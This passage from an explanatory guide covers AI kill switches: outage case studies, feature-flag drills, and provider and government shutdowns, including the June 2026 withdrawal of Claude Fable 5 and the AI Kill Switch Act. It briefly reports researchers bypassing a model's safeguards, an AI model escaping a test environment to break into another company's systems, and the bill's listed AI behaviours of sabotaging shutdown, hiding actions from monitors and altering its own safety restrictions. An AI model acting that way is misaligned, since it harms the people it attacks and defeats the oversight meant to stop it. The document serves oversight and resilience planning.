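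### Deleting harmful answers without losing the evidence

A thorough purge can destroy the only record of what customers saw. The shop needs the eight harmful answers to find the cause of the fault, and it needs to know who received the 160 further copies so it can warn them. The model's logs don't include answers served from the cache, so the app must log each one with the customer, time and cache key.

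The shop can stop serving a suspect answer and still keep it as evidence, because the harm comes from serving it, not from storing it. Before purging anything, the shop can copy the suspect entries to a separate store that the website can't read, along with their model, prompt and document versions and the times when the app served them. A versioned key leaves the originals in place only until they expire, so an investigator who arrives two days later will find nothing unless somebody has made the copy. Staff should also save the public page as customers saw it before asking search engines and archives to remove it.

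Keeping the copies is also risky, because they may contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, and an intruder would find the worst answers in one place. Only a few people should have access, and each set of copies should have a deletion date. EU privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, but makes an exception for data that an organisation needs for legal claims. A court or regulator may also require the shop to keep records that it would otherwise delete, so someone must be able to pause any automatic deletion of its caches and logs. In 2025 OpenAI's help page on shared links, *ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*, carried a notice that "recent legal developments" might affect how long it kept data for certain services.

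Public archives make the choice harder, because the same collection can both expose wrongdoing and endanger people. In one archived ChatGPT conversation that Digital Digging describes, a user claiming to be a lawyer for an energy company asked how to pay an indigenous Amazonian community as little as possible for its land. Nobody seems to have verified the claim, but a journalist would have good reason to want the page kept. In another, someone in an Arabic-speaking country had ChatGPT write a story attacking the president, and the conversation contained enough context to trace the user. Digital Digging withheld the archive addresses of both conversations. An archive could similarly close public access to a collection and let investigators apply to see particular pages.

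If an image tool has produced sexual pictures of children, the company may be breaking the law by copying them into its own evidence store. It should block access at once and follow its country's rules on reporting and preserving such material. It needs to look up those rules before an incident happens.

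## When the switch itself fails, and how to test it

A kill switch's code rarely runs, so a bug in it can go unnoticed for years. The service that delivers its commands can also go down, sometimes in the same incident that makes the switch necessary.

### Two Cloudflare outages, 17 days apart

Cloudflare's network passes requests between websites and their visitors. One of its products uses a machine-learning model to give each request a bot score, and websites can write rules that block requests with bad scores. The model needs a file listing its features, which are the traits of a request that it uses to compute the score. Bot operators change tactics quickly, so Cloudflare generates this file every five minutes and sends it to all its servers.

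The proxy, the program that routes the traffic, had room for 200 features, and the model used about 60. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) reports that a change to database permissions that day filled the model's feature file with duplicate entries and took it over the limit. (Prince describes the file as doubled in size, but 120 features would have fitted, so there must have been more duplicates than that.) The newer version of the proxy couldn't handle an oversized file, so it crashed and visitors got error pages.

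| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Visitors to customers' sites get the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two affected products to an older proxy, which reduces the errors |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the file is the cause |
| 14:24 | They stop generating and sending new files |
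| 14:30 | An earlier file is in place worldwide and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | The last affected services recover |

Cloudflare detected the problem in three minutes but took two hours to diagnose it. The database was being updated gradually, so the query that ran every five minutes could produce a good file or a bad one each time, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially after Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to fail at the same time.

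The older proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked bots turned away real visitors. To change those rules in Cloudflare's dashboard, customers had to be logged in, and the login page depended on Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for checking that a visitor is human, which had also failed. Customers who were not already logged in and had no Cloudflare API token could not reach the controls. Logins became unreliable again from 14:40 to 15:30, after the main fix, when a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard.

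Cloudflare promised more global kill switches, among other remedies. A switch for bot scoring might have saved much of the 53 minutes between finding the cause and restoring traffic, though it would not have helped with the diagnosis.

On 5 December, Cloudflare used a kill switch that caused the second outage. Engineers had begun to increase how much of each request Cloudflare's firewall examines, to protect customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. They were releasing that change in stages. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they followed a written procedure to turn it off with the kill switch. The tool had no effect on customers' traffic, but the command reached the whole network within about a minute, and sites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic began returning errors, Cloudflare (2025) reported.

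The tool's test rules were in a separate set, which the proxy ran when it came to a rule with the action "execute". Cloudflare had used the kill switch several times before, but never on an "execute" rule. In simplified form, the older proxy did this:

```
1  if the kill switch covers this rule:
2      skip it
3  else if rule.action is "execute":
4      run the separate set of rules
5      rule.execute = a record of where the results are

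   # later, when the proxy collects the results
6  if rule.action is "execute":
7      rule.execute.results = all_results[rule.execute.index]
```

Lines 1 and 2 worked as intended. Because the proxy skipped the rule, it never ran line 5, so `rule.execute` did not exist. The rule's action was still "execute", so the condition in line 6 was true. Line 7 then tried to read an index from the missing record, and the program returned an error instead of the web page. Checking in line 6 that `rule.execute` existed would have prevented the outage. The mistake had been in the code for many years but had no effect until somebody turned off a rule of this type.

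Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, three minutes after the change. Engineers reversed the command at 09:11, and all traffic was normal a minute later. The newer proxy, which had crashed in November, did not have this bug because Cloudflare had rewritten the code in Rust, a programming language that prevents this kind of error.

### Fast commands and cautious changes

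In December, Cloudflare used the same fast delivery system to send the command that triggered the bug and to reverse it, and each change spread in about a minute. If Cloudflare had sent the command in stages, the bug would have affected few customers, but reversing it in stages would have prolonged their outage. Google Cloud's outage in June 2025 also began with a change that reached every region in seconds.

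Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published two weeks after the second outage, describes near-instant changes as useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". This is fair for most settings, but less so for an emergency switch. If attackers were collecting 200 refunds a minute from the invented shop, turning its assistant off in five steps over 24 minutes would let through about 2,400 more refunds than turning it off immediately.

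A brief trial on one server would have exposed the December bug, which broke affected requests at once. But Cloudflare's alerts took three minutes, and in that time the shop's attackers would collect 600 refunds. It is better to do the slow testing in a drill beforehand, when the shop has time to try each setting on a test copy of the site, then on 1% of customers, then on everyone. In an emergency, a setting that has passed can go everywhere at once. An untried command should start on one server, unless the harm is spreading so fast that three minutes matter.

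Cloudflare planned to release settings as gradually as it releases software, to decide how each product should behave when something it depends on fails, and to make emergency access easier. It promised this by the end of March 2026 and, a little after that deadline, Cloudflare reported the work complete:

- **Settings:** A new system called Snapstone releases changes gradually, monitors their effects and reverses them automatically. It can handle data files like November's and control flags like December's.
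- **Failures:** A program that receives an unreadable file should keep using the last good one. If it has none, it fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than no service.
- **Access:** Engineers have a backup way into 18 key services. Previously only a handful of people had emergency access, and to few tools. More than 200 staff took part in a drill on 7 April.
- **Code:** AI reviewers check every change against written rules, including one that programs must verify the state of whatever they depend on.

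Cloudflare now rolls out settings gradually "in most cases", but it does not specify the exceptions or say whether they include its kill switches. Choosing the exceptions is the difficult part of the problem, and other companies would benefit from seeing how Cloudflare did it.

Cloudflare's list of outage reports includes one further failure of its own network in 2026, in February, which affected only some customers and came before the remedial work was finished. This is weak evidence that the remedies work, because a few quiet months may mean little. In Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), Hochstein points out that if 12 independent plane crashes fall at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month is about 1 in 19,000. Clusters are therefore normal, and two outages close together may also mean little. The analogy is imperfect, since Cloudflare's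 two outages both spread through fast global changes and so were not wholly independent. Hochstein strongly supports kill switches but warns that every reliability feature adds complexity and new ways to fail.

Gergely points out in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that staging every setting takes a lot of work, slows every release and brings no visible benefit when it succeeds. He concludes that smaller companies can do without it. This is reasonable for a company that would have to build the staging system itself, but the shop rents a flag service, which may well include staged releases already.

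### Flags that change by mistake

On 19 May 2025, a configuration change at Google accidentally disabled a flag that controlled how virtual machines reported their state, according to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025). The safety checks meant to make such changes gradual did not run, and the change spread quickly. Spot machines, which Google rents cheaply and can reclaim at short notice, got stuck while shutting down. The backlog made it slow to create any kind of machine in two American regions, but machines already running were unaffected.

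Monitoring alerted engineers after 45 minutes. They began the rollback more than six hours later, and it took 26 minutes. The incident lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes. A list of recent flag changes might have shortened the search, so the shop should show one beside its alarms and include changes that no person made directly.

GitHub has had two such accidents with Copilot, its AI programming assistant. In September 2025 it partly deployed a flag meant to relax request limits for some users. GitHub (2025) reported that the flag put the limiter into an invalid state, which blocked every request and disrupted most Copilot features for 25 minutes. In June 2026 an invalid configuration change made most of Copilot's frontier models unavailable for 54 minutes. GitHub (2026) plans to raise an alert when the number of available models suddenly drops, and to roll back the change automatically.

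That would have helped in June. But if GitHub has to withdraw several faulty models on purpose, the same rule could bring them back. Emergency commands need a label that exempts them from automatic rollback.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US financial regulator, traces the program's failure back nine years:

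1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test Power Peg again.
3. In July 2012 new code reused the flag that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. On 1 August orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server. Power Peg ran again and, without its counter, kept sending orders for trades it had already completed.

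In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Then a rollback made things worse. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now turned on Power Peg on those servers too. The shop could make the same mistake on a smaller scale by restoring last month's program but keeping this month's flags. It should save and restore the program and flags together.

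The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technical staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the program would have stopped the orders even though nobody yet knew why it was sending them. Knight's main monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts and did not show the limits staff were supposed to enforce.

### When the flag service is down

An outage at Amazon's cloud business disrupted LaunchDarkly for about 24 hours, starting on the night of 19 October 2025, Pacific time. LaunchDarkly's account divides the disruption into two phases, and a kill switch would have failed differently in each.

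During the first 12 hours, LaunchDarkly's website and API became unreliable, and affected customers could not log in to change a flag, although connections to their servers still worked normally. The website recovered at 11:40 a.m., and eight minutes later LaunchDarkly made a change to reduce its load that sent traffic along an old route with empty caches. Customers' programs retried repeatedly and overwhelmed the system that delivers flags, and the connection error rate for programs on servers reached about 99% worldwide. Customers could now change a flag, but their servers might not receive the change. Service for American customers did not fully recover until after midnight.

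FireHydrant, a LaunchDarkly customer, sells software that companies use to page their engineers. FireHydrant's *Service Status Update* (2025) reports that its stored flag values expired about 20 minutes after LaunchDarkly's change, and its flags fell back to "false". For 74 minutes, its customers could not manually page an engineer through its website or Slack, and one customer had login failures for 86 minutes. FireHydrant restored service by hard-coding the correct values. A running program keeps its last flag values only until its cache expires, and "false" is a poor default for a login system.

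During another outage, on 10 July 2026, LaunchDarkly told customers that their programs should continue with the last known flag values or the defaults in their code (*Web application unavailable and flag delivery evaluations have elevated failure rate*, 2026). But some programs that tried to connect during a period of about two and a half hours got errors saying that their credentials were invalid, and stopped trying. LaunchDarkly (2026) warned that these programs might receive no flag updates until somebody restarted them. It was still giving this advice three days later, and closed the incident on 29 July.

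If one of the shop's servers were in this state, an engineer could turn the assistant off and see "off" in the dashboard while that server kept answering customers for days. Every running copy should therefore report which version of the flag rules it holds, and an alarm should identify any copy that falls behind.

The shop also needs a way to stop the assistant without the flag service. It could keep a second setting in its own database, which its gateway for model calls reads every few seconds:

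```
allowed = assistant_mode is "live" or "earlier model"
          and backup_setting is not "stop"
```

The assistant runs only if both controls allow it, so either one can stop it. If the gateway can't read the backup setting, it should keep the last value it read, so that a database fault doesn't restart a stopped assistant or turn off a working one.

Staff must be able to reach the backup control when their usual tools are down, or they could be locked out like the customers who could not log in to Cloudflare. The shop should check whether its login system, paging system and emergency instructions page depend on the flag service or on the same cloud region. Easier access also helps intruders, but an emergency account that can only stop the assistant, and can't restart it or read customers' data, limits what they could do with it.

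### Removing dead flags but keeping the switch

Knight's loss began with code that should have been deleted years earlier, and such code is common. Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, examined the histories of two large open-source programs. GitLab's developers added 3,442 flags in about five years and removed 88% of them. The developers of Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of servers, added 603 in eight and a half years and removed 74%. (Developers sometimes rearranged the Kubernetes file, which made old flags look like removals and new additions, so those totals are somewhat too high.)

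Half of GitLab's flags lasted at least 185 days and half of Kubernetes' at least 734, about six release cycles in each case. A flag's age in days is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the project releases software. Tërnava also found 33 active flags that had already lasted longer than any flag their project had removed, and regards them as permanent in practice. The study proposes thresholds for a healthy number of flags, but it bases them on only two projects, so they are little more than a description of those projects.

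A good kill switch can look like a forgotten flag because nobody has changed it for months. The delivery company DoorDash classifies a flag as stale if it still appears in the code but has not changed for 90 days, unless someone has archived it or put it on an exclusion list. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports 1,659 stale flags among more than 56,000, with about 2,300 new flags a month.

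DoorDash now uses AI agents to remove feature flags from its code. An agent looks up each flag's live value, an engineer confirms it, and a second agent deletes the flag and makes that value permanent. In a test on 50 flags, engineers accepted 31 of the changes as they were and 14 after minor revision. Each change cost $4.79 and took 13.8 minutes on average, compared with an estimated one to two hours by hand. Chandratre and Datar observed no bugs from the 50 changes, but that result is consistent with a fault rate of up to about 6%, which would mean around 100 faulty removals across the backlog.

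The agents could also delete an emergency switch, as the cleanup did in the earlier AI summariser example. The exclusion list prevents this only if somebody remembers to use it.

It is safer to record a flag's purpose when creating it. Kubernetes developers note, beside a flag's definition, the release in which they should remove it. The shop could reject any new flag that lacks an owner or a date. The date is when the team must delete a release flag and the code it controls, or when the owner must next test an emergency switch. DoorDash assigns its cleanup tickets to the person who created the flag, but that person may have changed jobs, so a team should own each emergency switch. Nobody should reuse an old flag's name for a new purpose.

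### A drill for the support assistant

A full drill, like the earlier count of model calls, has to take place on the live site. Suppose the shop turns the assistant off for 21 minutes at a quiet time each month. The team allows one minute for the setting to spread and ten for accepted requests to finish, then spends the last ten counting any model calls that remain. Even at the average rate of traffic, each drill would send about 1,460 requests to the fallback, and a year of drills would affect about 0.05% of the assistant's requests.

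Testing only "off" every month is not enough, since Cloudflare's switch failed on one kind of rule after working on others. The shop has six more controls to test: the "earlier model" and "fixed reply" settings, the flags for refunds, summaries and reuse of stored answers to similar questions, and the backup control. Adding two of these to each monthly drill would cover all six every quarter. The team should also repeat a flag's test whenever somebody changes the code that reads it.

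These pass criteria use the figures from earlier examples. A company whose assistant could move large sums of money would need shorter times.

| What the team checks | Pass |
|---|---|
| The engineer on call logs in, finds the switch and uses it | Within five minutes, from the written instructions alone |
| Running copies report the new setting | All of them within one minute |
| Model calls for the assistant | None after 11 minutes, or in the ten minutes after that |
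| An agent halfway through a batch of test refunds | At most one more refund after the setting arrives |
| Stored answers from the shop's own caches | None after one minute |
| A test customer asks about a recalled heater | Gets the safety notice and can reach a person |
| Backup control, with the flag service and usual login unavailable | Assistant stopped within 15 minutes |
| Return to service | All customers have the assistant within 30 minutes, with no rise in errors |
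| List of flags | Every emergency switch has an owner and has passed a test in the past 90 days; no release flag is past its removal date |

An engineer who didn't build the switch should operate it during the drill, because the builder won't notice a missing step in the instructions. A drill in a quiet hour also doesn't test whether the fallback can handle the busiest hour. The shop can test that with simulated requests, or with one drill a year at a busy time with extra staff on hand.

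Drills are good at finding faults that occur every time, such as Cloudflare's December bug, but they are a poor measure of how often a switch fails at random. Twelve successful drills in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 22%, so the backup control is worth having however good the drill results are.

If a check fails, the team should fix the cause and repeat that check within days rather than wait for the next monthly drill. Until the check passes, the emergency instructions should tell engineers to use the backup control first.

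The team needs to practice restoring the assistant because customers come back all at once, as they did at Cloudflare's login page. If half of the 1,460 customers who got the fallback tried again in the first minute, the assistant would receive about 800 requests instead of the usual 69. The shop could restore it for 10% of customers, then half, then everyone, with five minutes between steps. The team may have deleted the original rollout flag by then, so "assistant-mode" must also be able to apply to a percentage of customers.

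The team should also check that nothing from the drill is still in use. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight ran a weekend recovery test with made-up market data. On Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the data to generate prices, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

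## When a provider or a government orders the shutdown

When a deployer rents its model, the provider can also slow, suspend or retire it. The deployer's feature flags don't change when the provider does this, so the deployer's dashboard can show the assistant as "live" while every call to the model fails.

GitHub's Copilot offers models from several providers. Three changes in the summer of 2026 gave its users very different amounts of warning.

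| Event | Warning | What Copilot users could do |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub retires six models on 1 September | 32 days | Move to a replacement that GitHub named |
| A provider's fault makes Claude Fable 5 unreliable on 30 July | None | Use another model for a while |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 on 12 June | None | Use another model, with no return date |

GitHub (2026) kept one of the six retiring models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for individual subscribers on annual plans. During the July fault, GitHub had to work with the provider to restore service (GitHub, *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors*, 2026). In June, GitHub (2026) told users that all the other Claude models still worked.

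Providers already have much of the technology for controlling a model in use. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting models, using four vendors' products as evidence. For 15 of them, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. But these mechanisms are ready only if the deployer cooperates and users have limited skill, and none of the 20 was adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can remove restrictions built into the model, but controls outside it can survive. For example, a provider that hosts a customer's modified model can still close the customer's account.

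The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The conclusion is still fairly safe for an ordinary shop, because the shop cannot resist when its provider cuts it off.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also make a provider use its switch. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) describes the Trump administration's handling of advanced models as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published its framework for these models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

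The episode that made this "voluntary" framework look compulsory had begun four months earlier, on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

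At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

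The order did not mention American users, but they lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because US export law treats giving a foreign national access, even inside the United States, as an export. *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, a note from the law firm Steptoe, cites this rule as the reason that users' nationality led to the shutdown.

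Anthropic left its other models running and asked the cloud companies that resold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to withdraw them. AWS announced at 9:26 p.m., about four hours after the letter arrived, that it was revoking access for all users in all regions, according to a copy of the notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). Microsoft's cloud platform and GitHub Copilot also lost Fable 5.

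*The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (The State of AI, 2026), a weak source for the details, reports that running sessions began to fail and new requests quietly fell back to a different model. The research firm Gartner also mentions an automatic fallback to Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. It advised customers not to rely on the fallback, but to decide for each task whether to use an approved substitute or pause the work.

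That was sensible advice. Suppose the invented shop had used Fable 5 through AWS and nobody had checked the assistant until 9 a.m. on Monday. By then it would have received about 250,000 requests. With an automatic fallback, most customers would have got an answer, but from a model the shop might never have tested with its refund tool. The shop's logs might also have recorded the model it requested instead of the one that produced the answer. The app should log and cache each answer under the model named in the response.

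On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

The model behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user gets a notice. Within days, some users complained of worse results. A deployer should therefore release a returning model in stages, as it would a new one.

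It is hard to judge whether the order was justified. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. This is a strong argument against the order if the tests were fair, but Anthropic is an interested party, and it says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The new classifier suggests that a narrower remedy was possible. However, Anthropic and the government took more than two weeks to reach that solution, and leaving the model running during that time could have been harmful if the danger had been real.

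Conner thinks the action may have been legitimate but objects to how the government took it. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he points out that a presidential order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing, ten days before the controls on Anthropic. Two weeks after those controls, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Alan Rozenshtein complains, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), that the United States has enormous power over these models but no coherent legal framework for using it.

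### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a framework for requiring AI kill switches, shortly after an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cites that incident and criticizes the Commerce Department's need to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models.

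These are the main terms of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026):

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Models covered | AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that run such a system or a product containing one, offer it to others as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates |
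| Required capabilities | Stop the model from running; end users' access; suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use; shut the system down |
| Reports | Within 15 days of learning of a covered incident |
| Notice of an order | The company tells operators and users "to the extent practicable", as soon as practicable |
| Appeal | The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and 60 days to go to court; the request for reconsideration does not pause the order |
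| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions |

The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue emergency orders through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. A request for reconsideration would fail if the Secretary didn't answer it within five days. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, the maximum penalty for defying an order would equal a year of that revenue after 25 days.

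The shop is too small for the bill to cover. Bhargava, whom TechTarget interviewed about the bill, expects this to reassure ordinary deployers. But an order to the shop's provider could still shut down the shop's assistant, and the shop could not appeal under the bill, which allows only the covered company to do so. The bill also sets no minimum notice period.

The bill lists throttling among the graduated measures that the Secretary must consider requiring, not among the four capabilities that companies must have, although Lieu's office describes it as requiring companies to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" their systems. The list also includes disabling a capability, suspending the system, shutting it down, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill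 contains nothing else on dependent operations, so a hospital or shop would still have to arrange its own fallback.

An emergency order requires a "covered incident" that has already happened, outside structured testing. There are four kinds:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.
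- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

Only the second kind requires any harm, so an agent that hides one trivial action from a monitor could trigger the power, although the Secretary's response must be proportionate. The June withdrawal would probably not have qualified, because Amazon's researchers found the bypass while testing the model and nobody has reported any damage from it. The bill leaves export controls in place, so the Commerce Department could use them again in a similar case.

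Under the bill, a company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and operating records, which would help investigators, but it need not deal with existing outputs by recalling stored answers, correcting false records or reversing payments. The bill also doesn't require drills, so although the government would check that the company had carried out an order, the company might discover only then that its switch doesn't work.

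In August, Rep. Ted Lieu's office was still urging Congress to pass the bill in 2026. The bill had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

Representative Kean has introduced another kill-switch bill in the House, and the Senate has its own, S. 5417. Six lawmakers from both parties have proposed separate requirements for AI developers, according to DW. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI. Conner regards the Frontier Act, another recent bill, as an early attempt to address some of the same problems as Lieu's bill. In September, California's governor issued an executive order to advance the creation of a kill switch.

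### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to be able to stop some AI systems, depending mainly on what the systems are for. The duties below apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that choose job applicants or assess people's credit. A customer-support assistant usually isn't high-risk, but one that also decides who can buy on credit might be.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Cutting off a refund agent's access to the model halfway through a payment might not meet this requirement.

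Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform deployers. Under Article 26, if using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay, even if the provider hasn't acted. None of the three articles expressly requires companies to reverse the effects of earlier outputs, though other laws may.

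As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies can check the amended Act for the current dates.

### Should governments have this power?

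Lieu and Moran mainly argue that no US law requires developers of powerful models to keep a working off switch. One supporter, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, compares such controls to the brakes that allow cars to go fast, because customers will trust AI with more important work if somebody can stop it. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll is weak support for any particular bill, because people can want an off switch in principle and still disagree about who should control it.

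Anthropic and its partners were able to stop both models on the evening of the June withdrawal without any such law, so the episode is weak evidence that a new kill switch is needed. It better supports the case for rules on when a government may order a shutdown. Even Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Conner favours a temporary power with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. The Kill Switch Act provides for court review and a report to Congress, but it sets no time limit on an order and exempts companies' confidential submissions from public-records requests.

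In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) object that it is "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The Kill Switch Act answers the question of who fairly well by naming the officials involved, and it lists the actions they may order. The objection is much stronger on when they may act, because "a goal that the developer did not intend" could describe many ordinary faults.

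The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which an AI attacks air traffic control and locks out its operators by changing the passwords on its own servers. A switch that depended on those passwords would be useless. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes controls at other levels, such as blocking network connections or disconnecting chips or a whole data centre. These may work when the software no longer responds to commands, but the broader ones also cut off customers unconnected to the incident. Any powerful shutdown control is also a target for attackers, so adding one creates a risk even if officials use it wisely.

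Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to identify an incident's source, the least disruptive way to stop it, who controls the necessary switch, and how to check that the measure worked. This information would have been useful in June, when a report about one technique led to the loss of both models worldwide. Blocking an account or an internet address may stop one attacker using a commercial model, but an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once.

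*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September. The full title quotes the objection that American systems would still overtake Britain. This is a reasonable argument against relying on a national switch to prevent a worldwide catastrophe, since Britain can't turn off a data centre in Texas. It is less persuasive for products sold in Britain, where a regulator could order a company to block British users. British customers also lost Fable 5 in June because of an American decision, so a country that declines to create its own switch can still be affected by another government's.

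DW makes a related objection that even a successful Kill Switch Act would depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Fines of $20 million a day would probably get a large American provider to cooperate, but they would do little to stop a foreign group from running downloaded weights on its own machines.

### What a deployer should prepare

The shop needs a second model that it has already tested with its prompts, documents and tools. In June, another Claude model would have been enough. But if a provider suspends the shop's whole account or has a general outage, only a model from another company will help. Buying the same model through a second cloud company would not protect the shop from an order like June's, because every cloud company would have to withdraw the model.

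The backup should probably be an older or less powerful model, because the US government has so far intervened with the newest ones. A model on the shop's own servers would keep working without any provider's permission. Such a model could still raise legal problems, since American officials have considered restricting Chinese models with downloadable weights, such as Kimi K3.

To keep the backup usable, the shop could send it 1% of normal traffic, or 1,000 requests a day. It should also ask the second provider for guaranteed capacity, because other customers of a suspended model will be looking for a substitute on the same evening. The app can then switch without waiting for an engineer:

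```
if assistant-mode is "live" and the main model refuses access
   or keeps failing for 60 seconds:
    use the backup model and alert the engineer on call
if the backup model also fails:
    give the fixed reply
```

The app should check "assistant-mode" in both kinds of failure, so that it never restarts an assistant that somebody deliberately turned off. The shop may also want to treat tasks differently, as Gartner advises. The backup could answer parcel questions immediately but handle refunds only after staff have confirmed that it uses the refund tool correctly.

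Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 days, much longer than a fixed reply can reasonably replace an assistant. If both models failed and 2% of the shop's requests were urgent, staff would have 2,000 urgent cases a day. At five minutes each, those would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. The shop should decide in advance which cases are urgent, such as recalled products and overdue refunds, and where the extra staff will come from. Staff will need access to orders and payments that doesn't depend on the assistant.

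Some companies already ask AI vendors for kill-switch terms in their contracts, according to TechTarget. The shop should ask for a fixed notice period, such as 90 days, before the provider retires a model, and for an immediate message to its on-call engineer when the provider suspends one. No provider can promise advance notice of a government order that takes effect at once, but it can promise to identify any substitute model in its responses and to let the shop refuse the substitute. It can also promise to keep the shop's logs available after a suspension, which the shop will need to find half-finished refunds. The shop should make the same promises to the partner shops that use its assistant, because it is their provider.
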